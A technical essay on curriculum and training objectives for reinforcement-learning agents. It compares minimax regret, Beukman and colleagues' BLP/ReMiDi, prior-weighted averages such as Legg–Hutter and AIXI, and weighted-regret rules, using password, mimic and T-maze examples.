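The maze experiments used Minigrid, a standard grid-world. In one experiment, each newly generated level had a 50% chance of being a T-maze. In another, each had a 50% chance of blindfolding the agent by replacing every observation with zeros. In both cases, PLR⊥ trained almost entirely on these levels, and ReMiDi solved more of the ordinary test mazes. PLR⊥ still solved many test mazes after training almost entirely blindfolded.

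A game with 64 levers shows most clearly how badly an agent can play on some levels and still satisfy MMR. One lever is correct, and the agent can see which one on some levels but not on others. The correct lever gives +1 and a wrong one −1 on visible levels, compared with +10 and −10 on hidden levels. Guessing at random on a hidden level gives an average return of about −9.7 and a regret of about 19.7. Always pulling a wrong lever on visible levels gives a regret of only 2, so it doesn't affect the agent's worst-case regret. ReMiDi and PLR⊥ both solved about 1 in 64 of the hidden levels, which is about the best that guessing can achieve. On the visible levels, ReMiDi was always right and PLR⊥ failed.

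In some levels of the robot experiments, a simulated robot had to walk forward while a disturbance changed its actions. In others, it had to match a hidden action and received a reward of +10,000 or −10,000. The table gives the mean return on walking tests without disturbances, with the standard deviation, over 10 training runs.

| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
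| PLR⊥ | −50 ± 2 | −19 ± 14 | 67 ± 19 | 126 ± 68 |
| Lowest-return levels | −49 ± 4 | −16 ± 3 | 86 ± 15 | 148 ± 67 |
| ReMiDi | 257 ± 35 | 321 ± 16 | 193 ± 2 | 344 ± 21 |

These are large differences, but Beukman and colleagues designed the tasks to contain irreducible regret. They also gave the algorithm exact knowledge of which trajectories overlap, and exact regret in all but the robot tasks. They acknowledge that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, both because a single policy could often do well on every level and because rough regret estimates make irreducible regret less of a problem.

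The first reason does not apply to the set of all programs, because password programs alone create irreducible regret. The second reason applies to long passwords, because their estimated regret stays at 0 if the agent never opens the lock. But in a T-maze, an agent that flips a coin soon finds the prize, so its best return is 1, its average return is 0, and its estimated regret stays at 1.

### Applying BLP to programs

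BLP does help with some sets of programs. Suppose the set contains a program for every password of up to 20 symbols, all with a blank screen, and some mazes that the agent can see and solve for a return of 1. Plain MMR guarantees a return of only about a millionth in the mazes. The first round of BLP makes the agent enter random symbols when the screen is blank, but does not constrain its behaviour in the mazes. Later rounds make it solve the mazes.

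However, Beukman and colleagues note that covering a set of levels can take as many rounds as there are levels. In this example, the shorter passwords still have more regret than the mazes, although the agent's behaviour on them is already fixed. The adversary may remove them one length at a time or one program at a time, so it reaches the mazes somewhere between round 21 and round 1,048,576. ReMiDi rejects levels that look the same as earlier ones, so it would skip all of these rounds.

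Beukman and colleagues also list two limitations. Their theory needs an equilibrium in each round, and the algorithm requires knowledge of which trajectories each level can produce. They do not discuss sets of all programs, so the consequences and examples below go beyond their paper.

**If the set of environments is infinite, BLP may never reach the ordinary mazes.** For each n, suppose the set contains a pair of T-mazes that display the number n and hide a prize of 1/2 + 1/(2n) in one arm. Choosing an arm by coin flip gives a regret of 1/4 + 1/(4n) on pair n. Every round has an equilibrium, and round n removes pair n. If the set also contains an ordinary maze with a best return of 1, BLP never reaches it, because there is always another pair with a regret above 1/4. The agent may therefore still have a regret of 1/4 in that maze, however many rounds BLP runs.

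Some infinite games have only approximate equilibria even in the first round, and these can lock in the wrong behaviour. Suppose the adversary in the original T-maze example chooses an ordinary maze with probability 0.001, and the agent fails there with a regret of 0.9. The agent could reduce its average regret by only 0.0009, and the adversary could gain only 0.0001 by changing its strategy. The two are very close to equilibrium, but the ordinary maze is in the support, so the next round preserves the agent's failure. This can also happen in finite sets, and training reaches only approximate equilibria.

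Realisable trajectories are also hard to identify. Because of the halting problem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever displays a particular screen. If running time is limited, ReMiDi can check this by running the agent's actions on every saved level, but a buffer of 256 levels, the size used for the mazes, cannot represent a million locks that all look different.

A password program that shows random pictures makes every sequence of pictures possible. If it is in the first support, the agent's behaviour on every such sequence is fixed for as long as the program runs, even on sequences that look exactly like an ordinary maze. Training will have barely shaped that behaviour, because these sequences almost never appear. For random environments, Beukman and colleagues suggest ignoring trajectories whose probability under earlier adversaries is below a threshold. But every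 individual trajectory of random pictures is below any reasonable threshold, so this rule would let later rounds change all of the agent's responses to that program.

### Mimic programs

A mimic program looks like another level until the last step. Suppose that in an ordinary maze the agent has to walk to a door and press a left or right button, and either button gives a reward of 0.9. Two mimics run the same maze and display the same screens. In one, the left button gives +1 and the right gives −1, and in the other the rewards are swapped. An agent that never reaches the door gets 0 in all three programs.

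| Regret | Ordinary maze | First mimic | Second mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Walk to the door and press at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both policies are MMR policies. Suppose training finds the one that stands still, while the adversary chooses each mimic half the time. This is an equilibrium, because no policy can average more than 0 against that adversary. The trajectory in which the agent stands at the start is now realisable, so the next round holds the policy fixed on it. The ordinary maze begins in exactly the same way, so the agent never leaves that trajectory. BLP therefore allows a regret of 0.9 on a maze that the agent could solve without doing worse on any other level. BLP can also produce the policy that walks to the door, depending on which policy training finds in the first round.

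This is consistent with all three theorems. The worst remaining regret did not rise, and standing still is optimal for an agent that is certain it is in a mimic. But walking to the door does as well in the mimics and better in the ordinary maze, so it dominates standing still, which shows that a BLP policy can be dominated.

Discarding dominated policies would solve the problem in this set of three programs, but it wouldn't help in the set of all programs, where no policy dominates another, as Leike and Hutter showed. That larger set also contains a program that displays the same maze and gives a reward of 0.9 for standing still.

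Some imitations force the agent to fail. Imagine a maze with ten junctions, each with a sign that points left or right. An honest program gives a reward of 1 if the agent follows all ten signs. Another 1,023 programs show the same maze and signs, but each rewards a different sequence of turns. The agent learns nothing about the reward until the end, so it cannot tell which program it is in while choosing its turns. It can minimise its largest regret only by choosing each sequence with probability 1/1,024. The MMR policy therefore ignores the signs and has a regret of 0.999 in the honest maze. All MMR policies act the same way here, so neither BLP nor any other tie-breaking method can improve on this.

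### Changing the order or breaking ties differently

BLP handles levels in order of regret, but it could instead start with the shortest programs. Each round would take all programs of the next length, fix the agent's behaviour on shorter ones, and minimise worst-case regret on the new ones. If running time is also limited, each round has a finite set of levels, so an equilibrium exists. The procedure would reach every program after finitely many rounds.

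This order helps against mimics. If the ordinary maze takes 500 characters and a mimic needs an extra line, the agent learns to walk to the door before the mimics appear in training. In the maze with signs, a program that rewards following them doesn't have to store a sequence of turns, so it can be shorter than most competing programs. One dangerous competitor, which rewards doing the opposite of every sign, is only slightly longer because it needs one extra negation.

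A policy chosen in this order may not be an MMR policy for the whole set. This doesn't matter if v is 1, because the guarantee was already empty. A more serious objection is that a short program takes absolute priority over longer ones. Suppose a 500-character program gives a reward of 0.01 for opening a door, and a thousand programs of 510 characters look the same but give a reward of 1 for leaving it shut. The agent opens the door and has a regret of 1 in each of the thousand longer programs. The order also depends on the programming language, because a new built-in command can make a mimic shorter than the maze it copies.

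**Stopping early** saves computation, and ReMiDi does a version of this by using two to four buffers. It gives a useful guarantee only if the first few rounds deal with all the levels that have high irreducible regret. Suppose there are passwords of 20, 19, 18, 17 and 16 symbols, each length shown with a different screen colour. After four rounds, which deal with the four longest passwords, the guaranteed return on a visible, solvable maze with a best return of 1 is only 2^(−17), less than a hundred-thousandth. With hundreds of colours, the agent would need hundreds of rounds to get a useful guarantee.

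Beukman and colleagues suggest leximin-style regret as future work. This rule sorts each policy's regrets from largest to smallest and prefers the policy with the lower regret at the first position where the lists differ. In the mimic example, walking to the door gives (1, 1, 0), which beats (1, 1, 0.9) for standing still. Unlike BLP, leximin counts regret on every remaining level, including those that look the same as the worst ones.

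If the agent can randomise, adding copies of a program to a finite set does not change the regrets that leximin selects. At the optimum, the agent can lower its regret on one level only by raising it on another where its regret is already at least as high, and copies don't affect this condition. This is useful for programs because adding a comment to one is enough to make a new copy.

Leximin is less helpful once the set contains the program that pays 0.9 for standing still. Under leximin, the agent then walks to the door half the time and averages 0.45 in the ordinary maze. An infinite set may have no largest regret, in which case there is no list to compare.

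Leximin also lets a tiny improvement in the worst regret outweigh any loss further down the list, so it prefers a policy with regrets (0.999, 0.9) to one with (1, 0). *Leximin Approximation* (2023) defines approximate optimality with a margin of error, and both policies would count as approximately optimal if the margin were large enough. The second position still matters under that definition. In one of the paper's examples, a solution fails because its second-smallest utility is 10 when 40 is possible.

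Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, lists nine related refinements of Nash equilibrium that an algorithm can compute in polynomial time, but BLP is not among them. These results also assume a finite game tree written out in full, and a tree for the regret game would need a branch for every program. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form* (2026) explains that refinements that compare whole strategies are harder still to compute because the number of strategies can grow exponentially with the size of the game's description.

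### Keeping every level in play

In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) address stagnation differently, by rewarding the adversary for spreading its choices across levels as well as for finding high scores. If the scores are regrets, the adversary's best distribution gives each level a probability proportional to e^(regret/α), where α sets the strength of the reward for spreading.

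With α = 0.1, an ordinary maze with a regret of 0.9 gets about 37% as much weight as a T-maze with a regret of 1. The agent therefore keeps practising on ordinary mazes until it can solve them. But the number of bad levels now matters. If the set contains the 1,048,576 passwords of 20 symbols instead of the T-mazes, the adversary picks the ordinary maze about once in 2.8 million episodes.

Monette and colleagues prove that, for a finite number of levels, their method converges to a point where small changes by the agent or the adversary bring little gain. This is a weaker condition than minimax regret. Their proof also requires the adversary to give every level a minimum probability ξ. In the mimic example, this breaks the tie correctly, because any positive chance of the ordinary maze makes walking to the door better than standing still. The incentive is small, though, and ξ must shrink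 as the set grows because it can be at most 1/N for N levels.

In their experiments, Monette and colleagues also replace regret with a version of learnability, which scores a level p(1 − p) when the agent solves it with probability p. Mitsides and colleagues use learnability for generated programs too. The T-mazes stay in training under this score. An agent that flips a coin solves each of them with probability 1/2, so each maze gets the highest possible score, 0.25, although the agent has nothing left to learn there.

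Infinitely many programs cannot all have the same positive minimum probability, just as they cannot have a uniform distribution. The minimums would have to shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite, and someone would have to decide which programs get the larger ones.

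## Weighting programs by a prior

Suppose someone has given every program p a weight w(p), and the weights add up to 1. A weighted average can then replace the worst case. The prior-weighted objective picks the policy with the highest expected return,

V(π) = Σ w(p) U(π, p),

where the sum runs over all programs. This is domain randomisation with programs as levels. As before, returns lie between 0 and 1.

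### Expected return and expected regret

Write M(p) for the best return that any policy can earn on program p. The expected regret of π is

Σ w(p) [M(p) − U(π, p)] = Σ w(p) M(p) − V(π).

The first sum on the right does not depend on π, so the policy with the highest expected return also has the lowest expected regret. In the main setting of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where the policy observes the level, the first sum equals the highest expected return a single policy can achieve. Otherwise, the sum exceeds that return by the irreducible regret, but the ranking of policies stays the same.

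This makes training simpler. PAIRED and its successors rely on estimates of the best return on each level, which are hard to obtain, but an agent can maximise V(π) without them.

### The Legg–Hutter measure and AIXI

A natural choice is to weight a program of n bits by 2^(−n), so that each extra bit halves the weight. The language is usually chosen so that no complete program is the beginning of another, for example by ending every program with a marker. If a fair coin then decides each bit until a program is complete, a given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so the weights add up to at most 1. If every string of bits were a program, the 2^n programs of each length n would have a total weight of 1, and the whole sum would be infinite.

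Many different texts define the same environment. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) therefore gave an environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) U(π, ν),

summed over all computable environments. Any prior that gives every computable environment a positive weight is called universal.

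AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent with the highest score. It starts with the prior weights and lowers the weight of programs that predicted its observations badly. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, taking into account what it would learn. No algorithm can compute AIXI, but Leike and Hutter show that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to its score. A table can store AIXI's actions for the first k steps, and discounting makes later rewards negligible when k is large.

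### What a prior repairs

Password programs made the minimax guarantee empty, but they don't cause this problem when programs are weighted by a prior. Any policy's chances of opening the 2^n locks with n-symbol passwords add up to 1, so its average return over them is 2^(−n). Since this average is the same for every policy, these programs don't affect which policy scores higher if they have equal weight. Under Kolmogorov weights they have a slight effect, because a password of twenty zeros has a shorter description than a random one. An optimal agent facing a blank screen would therefore try simple passwords first, which seems sensible.

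A prior also handles imitations that no tie-breaking rule could. In the maze with ten signposted junctions, MMR makes the agent ignore the signs because 1,023 other programs imitate the honest one. Suppose most of these are 10 bits longer than the honest program because they have to store a sequence, and the one that rewards the opposite of every sign is 4 bits longer. The honest program then has 1,024 times the weight of a typical competitor and 16 times the weight of the opposite one. Each sequence of turns earns a reward in exactly one program, so the agent does best by choosing the sequence that the heaviest program rewards, which means following the signs.

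Beukman and colleagues point out that the levels with the highest regret may be rare, while minimax regret policies can differ greatly on common ones. Under a prior, a group of programs with total weight 0.001 can change a policy's average by at most 0.001, however odd they are.

Weighting programs by a prior also removes the need for an adversary or an equilibrium. If actions and observations are finite and rewards are bounded and discounted, an optimal policy exists for any prior. It can be deterministic, because a mixture of policies never beats the best policy in it. In the integer game, where program n gives a reward only if the agent names a number of at least n, every policy had a worst-case regret of 1. With weights of 2^(−n), naming 20 has an average regret of less than one millionth. There is still no optimal number, because a larger one always does slightly better, but the agent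 can make its average regret as close to zero as it likes.

Sampling can check a claim about an average. For a fixed policy, the mean return on 10,000 programs drawn independently from the prior has a standard error of at most 0.005, but a sample of this size gives little information about the worst program.

### What an average leaves unprotected

Suppose a policy has an expected regret of ε. Regret is never negative, so one program's contribution to the average cannot exceed the total. This gives w(p) × Regret(π, p) ≤ ε, or

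Regret(π, p) ≤ ε / w(p).

The table shows how small ε must be for this bound to keep the regret on one program below 0.1.

| Length of program | Weight | Expected regret needed | Average number of draws before it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | About 10^(−3) | About 10^(−4) | About a thousand |
| 20 bits | About 10^(−6) | About 10^(−7) | About a million |
| 40 bits | About 10^(−12) | About 10^(−13) | About a trillion |
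| 800 bits (100 bytes) | About 10^(−241) | About 10^(−242) | About 10^241 |

A hundred bytes is a line or two of Python, so the bound is useless for programs of any realistic length. It cannot be improved in general, because a policy that recognises one program p and fails only there has a regret of exactly ε/w(p) on that program.

Perfect optimisation doesn't always help either, because ε includes the irreducible regret when the agent cannot see the program. Suppose two T-mazes look the same and give a reward of 1 for the correct arm and 0 for the other. The correct arm is the left one in the first maze, which has weight 0.9, and the right one in the second, which has weight 0.1. The optimal policy always turns left. Its expected regret is 0.1, and its regret in the second maze is 1, which is the most the bound allows.

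Password programs are also a problem when optimisation is imperfect. If they have 99% of the weight and ordinary mazes have the other 1%, an exactly optimal policy still solves every maze that the agent can recognise and solve. But a policy that fails in all the mazes is within 0.01 of that optimum, and the agent learns nothing from 99% of its training episodes.

A prior protects families of programs better than single ones. If a family has total weight w(A), the average regret over it is at most ε/w(A), even if every member has a tiny weight. More generally, if a deployment distribution never gives a program more than C times its prior weight, expected regret in deployment is at most Cε. A designer can therefore limit the average regret on a family to ε/λ by reserving a share λ of training for it, but this requires knowing which family to protect. With λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is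 0.1.

Goal misgeneralisation can return for the same reason. If the programs that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended goal have a total weight of at most ε, a policy can pursue the proxy and still be within ε of the best average. Their total weight depends on how many there are as well as on their length. Suppose the program for cheese in the corner of a 13 × 13 maze needs no coordinates, while any other position takes log₂ 169 ≈ 7.4 extra bits. Each of the other 168 programs has 1/169 of the weight of the corner program, but together they weigh almost as much as it does, so the prior covers misplaced cheese well. A single special case can get much less weight. If the cheese is poisonous whenever a certain lamp is lit, and that rule takes 20 extra bits, the program with the rule has about a millionth of the weight of the program without it.

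Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove a similar contrast for predictors, which forecast the next symbol of a sequence and take no actions. They define total error as the sum of squared errors in the forecast probabilities. An exact Bayesian predictor has a total error of order log(1/w) on an environment of weight w, because the data soon outweigh a low prior. If a predictor's average log-loss exceeds the optimum by η, its total error on that environment can grow by order η/w, but the increase averaged over the prior is at most about 0.7η.

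The worst case uses an environment with a weight of about one in a million, whose sequence opens with a string that has about the same probability under the prior. After that opening, the construction replaces the next 1,000 forecasts with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only in one in a million sequences, so the average loss rises by at most 0.001 bits. In the chosen environment, however, each coin flip adds 1/2 to the error, for a total of 500, while the exact predictor's total error would be about 14 at most.

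Li and Teng's result is in a preprint, and they state that they drafted all the proofs with AI tools and then checked them. The result concerns errors that a small average loss permits, which real networks may not make. The bound of ε/w(p) for agents does not depend on their result, since it follows from regret being non-negative.

### The weights depend on the programming language

Program length is defined only relative to a language. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* describes how giving a frequently used piece of code its own name shortens every program that contains it. If a routine takes 200 bits to write out and its new name takes 8, each program that uses it once gets 2^192 times as much prior weight.

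The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of universal language can matter. For any two universal languages, there is a constant c such that the shortest programs for any environment differ in length by at most c bits. This is because a program in one language can run in the other if an interpreter comes first, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters. The theorem is reassuring for prediction because the number of mistakes that Solomonoff's ideal predictor makes on a deterministic sequence is at most proportional to the length of the sequence's shortest program. Changing the language therefore raises this bound by at most a fixed number of mistakes, however long the sequence is.

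The reassurance is weaker for predictors that are only nearly optimal. Li and Teng show that the average error of such predictors can grow by an amount of order c + 4^c η. For an interpreter of c = 20 bits, the factor 4^c is about a trillion, and real interpreters are much longer.

Leike and Hutter show that there can be no invariance theorem for agents that act. A predictor sees the next symbol whether or not its forecast was right, but an agent learns only about the actions it takes, so a bad prior can stop it from ever taking the right ones.

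A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. The construction starts with a computable policy π, such as always pressing Left, and a small number δ. It adds an environment that behaves like an ordinary universal mixture of programs as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. This environment has a prior weight of 1/2, and the ordinary mixture has a weight of δ/2. While the agent presses Left, both make the same predictions, so nothing it observes changes their relative weights. The agent therefore believes that pressing Right leads to zero reward forever with probability 1/(1 + δ), which makes its expected reward less than δ. With δ = 0.01, it keeps pressing Left as long as it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so, even if Right would give a reward of 1 at every step.

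This prior still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is universal. It also needs little bias, since a program in the original language becomes only about log₂(1/δ) bits longer in the new one, or about 7 bits for δ = 0.01. Translating the other way requires a description of π, which is short if π is "always press Left". A rule requiring each language to have a short interpreter in the other would therefore not exclude this prior.

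Leike and Hutter's indifference prior makes every policy equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. It uses a new programming language in which each program starts with m random bits, which scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. The agent's actions therefore have no effect on the average outcome over those bits. This turns every environment into a password program, so the cancellation that removed passwords from the comparison now removes all differences between policies. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a "Gödel prior", which stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

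The Legg–Hutter measure has the same weakness. Languages can be chosen so that AIXI built for another language scores close to 0 while the best possible score is close to 1, or so that doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call these languages unnatural, and ordinary Python resembles neither, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily languages simulate each other, and found that the weights he sought do not exist.

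If a policy is optimal for a prior, no other policy dominates it, but over all computable environments this is true of every policy. The choice of programming language matters less when mistakes are reversible. If the environment is fully observed, the agent can always return to any state, and its planning horizon grows without limit, then a Bayes-optimal agent eventually acts optimally whatever its prior.

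### Predictors trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on the output of random programs. If a network learns to predict this output with the lowest possible average loss, it behaves like a Bayesian predictor that uses the same prior over programs. When the prior weights each program by 2^(−length), this is Solomonoff's predictor.

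They designed a small universal programming language with seven instructions, in which every string is a valid program. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and produced up to 256 symbols. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes and measured how much worse each network's predictions were than those of the true source.

Larger networks did better. All of them had a lower loss than an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, but the bound is loose, so they may still be far from the ideal. Predictions were worse for sequences from longer programs. Transformers trained on these sequences also became slightly more accurate on 15 unrelated algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. A separate experiment used simpler random sources, for which the exact Bayesian answer is known. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM, an older type of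 network, matched that answer. The transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training.

Most random programs produce dull output. Grau-Moya and colleagues increased the share of interesting programs 137-fold by sampling from a different distribution. They prove (Theorem 9) that the prior stays universal if the new distribution is computable, gives every finite program text a positive probability, and gives a program's first n symbols a probability that shrinks to zero as n grows. Their proof shows that reweighting programs this way has the same effect as switching to another universal language. Universality is a good guarantee for prediction but a weak one for agents, because the dogmatic prior is also universal.

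Later work has moved towards natural data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that a model trained first on random computations and then on real data learns faster and generalises better. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed universal prior with a generator that adapts to the learner. Their generator writes programs for a minimal universal machine, and a second network learns to predict the output. They first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program can produce such output by printing random bytes. They chose instead to reward programs that push the learner's parameters in the direction those parameters have recently been moving.

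With more computing power, the adaptive version got better at handling text, images, speech and music that neither network had trained on. The learner trained on the fixed prior improved much more slowly. Cowsik and colleagues used text and DNA to tune the settings of both versions, so the comparison isn't entirely free of natural data. Still, it suggests that weighting programs by length alone is an inefficient way to choose training material, even if the objective is clean.

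All these experiments concern prediction. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a review by some of the same researchers, cites some evidence for agents. Networks trained on simple bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, learned to act like the exact Bayesian solution. AdA, a large agent trained on a vast range of generated 3D tasks, adapted to new ones within a few episodes. Neither the bandit networks nor AdA trained on a universal prior over programs.

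### Keeping a curriculum tied to a known distribution

The designer may know how often different situations occur in deployment, and a curriculum that favours high-regret levels distorts those frequencies. In the original T-mazes, the two arms give rewards of +1 and −1. If the good arm is on the left in 90% of deployment, always turning left earns 0.8 on average, but the coin flip that MMR selects earns 0.

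Minqi Jiang and colleagues addressed this in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) with a method called SAMPLR. The curriculum still picks levels by estimated regret, but the agent learns from simulated steps that follow the true frequencies. At each step, SAMPLR draws the hidden parameters from the true distribution, given what the agent has observed so far, and simulates the agent's action under those parameters. In the T-maze example, turning left earns 0.8 on average in these simulated steps, whichever maze the curriculum picked, so the agent learns to turn left.

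Jiang and colleagues prove that this method preserves optimality under the true distribution if the curriculum and the true distribution share support, meaning that whatever is possible under one is possible under the other. Shared support is hard to achieve with programs, because a buffer of a few thousand saved programs assigns zero probability to all the others. The method also has to work out which programs are consistent with the agent's observations and restart them in a chosen state. Doing this over all programs requires the calculation that makes AIXI uncomputable. It is much more realistic within a single generated program, as long as the code lists its random choices and their probabilities.

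Often the designer has only a sample of levels. *DRED* (Garcin et al., 2024) found that existing UED methods can shift the training distribution far enough to hurt performance on new levels from the target distribution. DRED instead trains a generative model on an initial set of levels and draws new training levels from it, which adds variety while keeping the curriculum close to the sample. But a situation missing from the sample may well be missing from the generated levels too, so the method offers little protection against rare distinguishing levels.

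### A language model as the prior

A language model that writes environments could play the same role for code. Its probability P(p) for a program p defines a code length of −log₂ P(p) bits, so drawing programs from the model amounts to weighting them by 2^(−length) in a language where the model does the decoding. Conventional programs are short in that language. If a familiar game takes 300 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.8, the game's code length is about 97 bits. Thirty tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 have a code length of about 500 bits if the model gives each one a probability of 1 in 100,000.

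These weights therefore reflect what people tend to write, and reflect simplicity only indirectly. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good prediction does not show that a model weights programs by 2^(−length). Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic, and regard training on diverse text and code as training on a heavily biased but approximately universal distribution. But they concede that the Bayesian theory gives no guarantee outside the training distribution, and that human-made data do not cover the output of every program.

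An agent's guarantee depends more on how the model's weights compare with deployment. Suppose 1% of deployment consists of situations that the model generates with a total probability of one in a billion. The ratio C is then at least 10 million, and expected regret under the model must be below 10^(−8) to guarantee an average regret of 0.1 in deployment. Someone who knows about those situations can easily raise their share λ by asking for them in the prompt.

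The prior also has to stay fixed, but in the system of Mitsides and colleagues it shifts as the agent learns. Each policy update then improves a slightly different average, and the final policy need not have low expected regret under any one of the priors. A claim about expected regret should therefore specify the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings and any filter that removes programs. Sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens give many programs zero probability, so the bound does not limit the agent's regret on them.

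A language model could produce a mild version of the dogmatic prior. If nearly all the environments it writes end the episode with no reward after an unusual action, the optimal policy is to avoid unusual actions, including in the few environments where they would increase reward. More exploration during training would not change this, because the policy is optimal for that prior. But the bias would be easy to measure, since trying unusual actions in 1,000 newly generated programs would estimate the share that penalize them to within about three percentage points.

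## Choosing between the worst case, the average and rules in between

Minimax regret (MMR), its refinement BLP and the prior-weighted average can choose different policies from the same set of programs. In the example below, the agent may face an ordinary maze, a rare maze where pursuing the proxy goal does not achieve the intended goal, a maze with a sealed goal, or one of the 1,024 password programs with ten-bit passwords. The weights and returns are invented.

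| Level | Weight | A: intended goal | B: random moves | C: proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maze | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Distinguishing maze | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Password programs | 0.09 in total | About 0.001 | About 0.001 | About 0.001 |
| Unsolvable maze | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct password pays 1, and all three policies guess, entering each string with probability 1/1,024.

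### What the earlier rules choose

| Rule | Quantity compared | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Lowest return | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| MMR | Largest regret | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | Tie |
| BLP, after the passwords | Largest regret on the remaining levels | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | A |
| Average | Expected return | 0.8182 | 0.0910 | 0.8101 | A |

The unsolvable maze causes a tie under maximin, and the passwords cause a tie under MMR. BLP selects A, provided the agent can tell a password program from a maze.

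Choosing by the average also gives A, but A leads C by only 0.0081. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could therefore produce C. This is an instance of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' expected-value theorem, with α = 0.009 and ε = 0.01.

BLP and the average rank different policies second, which matters if training never finds A. The worst case on the mazes puts B, the random policy, ahead of C by 0.8 to 0.9. The average puts C far ahead of B because C solves the maze that has 90% of the weight.

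### Capping length and running time

A designer can keep MMR and admit only programs up to a certain length and running time. This finite game has a solution, but the solution is useful only if the cap excludes long passwords.

Suppose the weights come from program length, with each extra bit halving the weight. The distinguishing maze is then about 6.6 bits longer than the ordinary one, and each password program is about 13.3 bits longer. With a cap 10 bits above the ordinary maze, MMR picks A, which has no regret. A cap 5 bits above it excludes the distinguishing maze, so A ties with C. A cap 15 bits above it admits the password programs, and all three policies tie. MMR picks A alone only if the cap falls within a range less than seven bits wide, and the designer doesn't know where that range is.

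With real code there may be no window, because password programs can be shorter than mazes. A cap could still limit password length. If the longest password has n symbols, A's largest regret is 1 − 2^(−n). MMR picks A alone if n is at most 2. At n = 3, A and B tie at 0.875 and C is worse at 0.9. From n = 4, all three tie. But a running-time limit low enough to rule out four-symbol passwords would also rule out most mazes.

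In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) found the same sensitivity in infrastructure planning. Electricity planners use minimax regret to avoid assigning probabilities to possible futures, but Anderson and Zachary argue that the rule often replaces arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. If a decision consists of n numbers from a convex set, each scenario's regret is quasi-convex, and the minimax solution is unique, then at most n + 1 scenarios determine that solution. Neural networks do not meet these conditions, but in the example above the passwords alone determine the MMR value.

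### Multiplying regret by a weight

Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, keep the maximum but discount unlikely hypotheses. Their rule starts from a set of probability distributions, each with a weight between 0 and 1. It picks the option whose largest product of weight and expected regret is as small as possible. With equal weights this is ordinary minimax expected regret, and with a single distribution it is the average. If each distribution puts all its probability on one program, the rule minimises the largest value of

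w(p) × Regret(π, p).

In the example, this is 0.00009 for A, 0.0081 for C and 0.72 for B, so the rule picks A. The rule also works for infinite sets of programs. When returns lie between 0 and 1, the product never exceeds w(p), so only finitely many programs can have a product above any given positive threshold.

The rule helps less against training error, because A leads C by only 0.0080, slightly less than under the average. If the largest product of weight and regret is z, regret on program p is at most z/w(p), which is as weak for rare programs as the bound from the average.

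The result also depends on how the designer counts programs. Halpern and Leung's weights belong to distributions, so a designer could treat the passwords as one distribution with weight 0.09. A and C would then tie at 0.0899. They also tie if the passwords stay separate but the distinguishing maze is split into 100 versions that share its weight. C's largest product on any version is then 0.000081, less than the 0.000088 that every policy has on each password.

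In Halpern and Leung's update rule, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability of its observation under the corresponding distribution, then rescales so that the largest weight is 1. Once the agent sees a maze, the weights of the blank-screen passwords drop to 0. If it sees that it is in the distinguishing maze, the ordinary maze's weight also drops to 0, and C's regret of 0.9 counts in full. An average recomputed after the observation would separate A from C just as clearly. The margins above are small because training scores a whole policy in advance.

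This updating nearly fixes the local rule that failed in Beukman and colleagues' betting example, where the signal is right 99% of the time. With updated weights of 1 and 1/99, the agent follows the signal with probability 0.99. Its regret falls from $100 to $3.96, close to the $2 it would have if it always followed the signal. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) reports a similar failure in learning from repeated signals. If the worst case is chosen separately for each set of observed signals, minimax regret stays the same however many signals arrive.

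### Limiting the adversary's choice of distribution

Anderson and Zachary also consider an adversary that may choose only from a limited set of distributions. In their planning problems, for instance, the adversary might not be allowed to make an extreme scenario more likely than the core scenario it extends. For programs, a simple limit is that the adversary cannot raise any program's probability above ten times its prior weight.

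The adversary can then raise the total weight of the passwords from 0.09 to 0.9, which gives A a score of 0.899. Against C, it also raises the weight of the distinguishing maze from 0.009 to 0.09, which gives C a score of 0.980. B scores 0.979. A leads C by 0.081, ten times its lead under the average, so a training error of 0.01 no longer hides the difference. If the same limit holds in deployment, a policy's average regret there cannot exceed its score.

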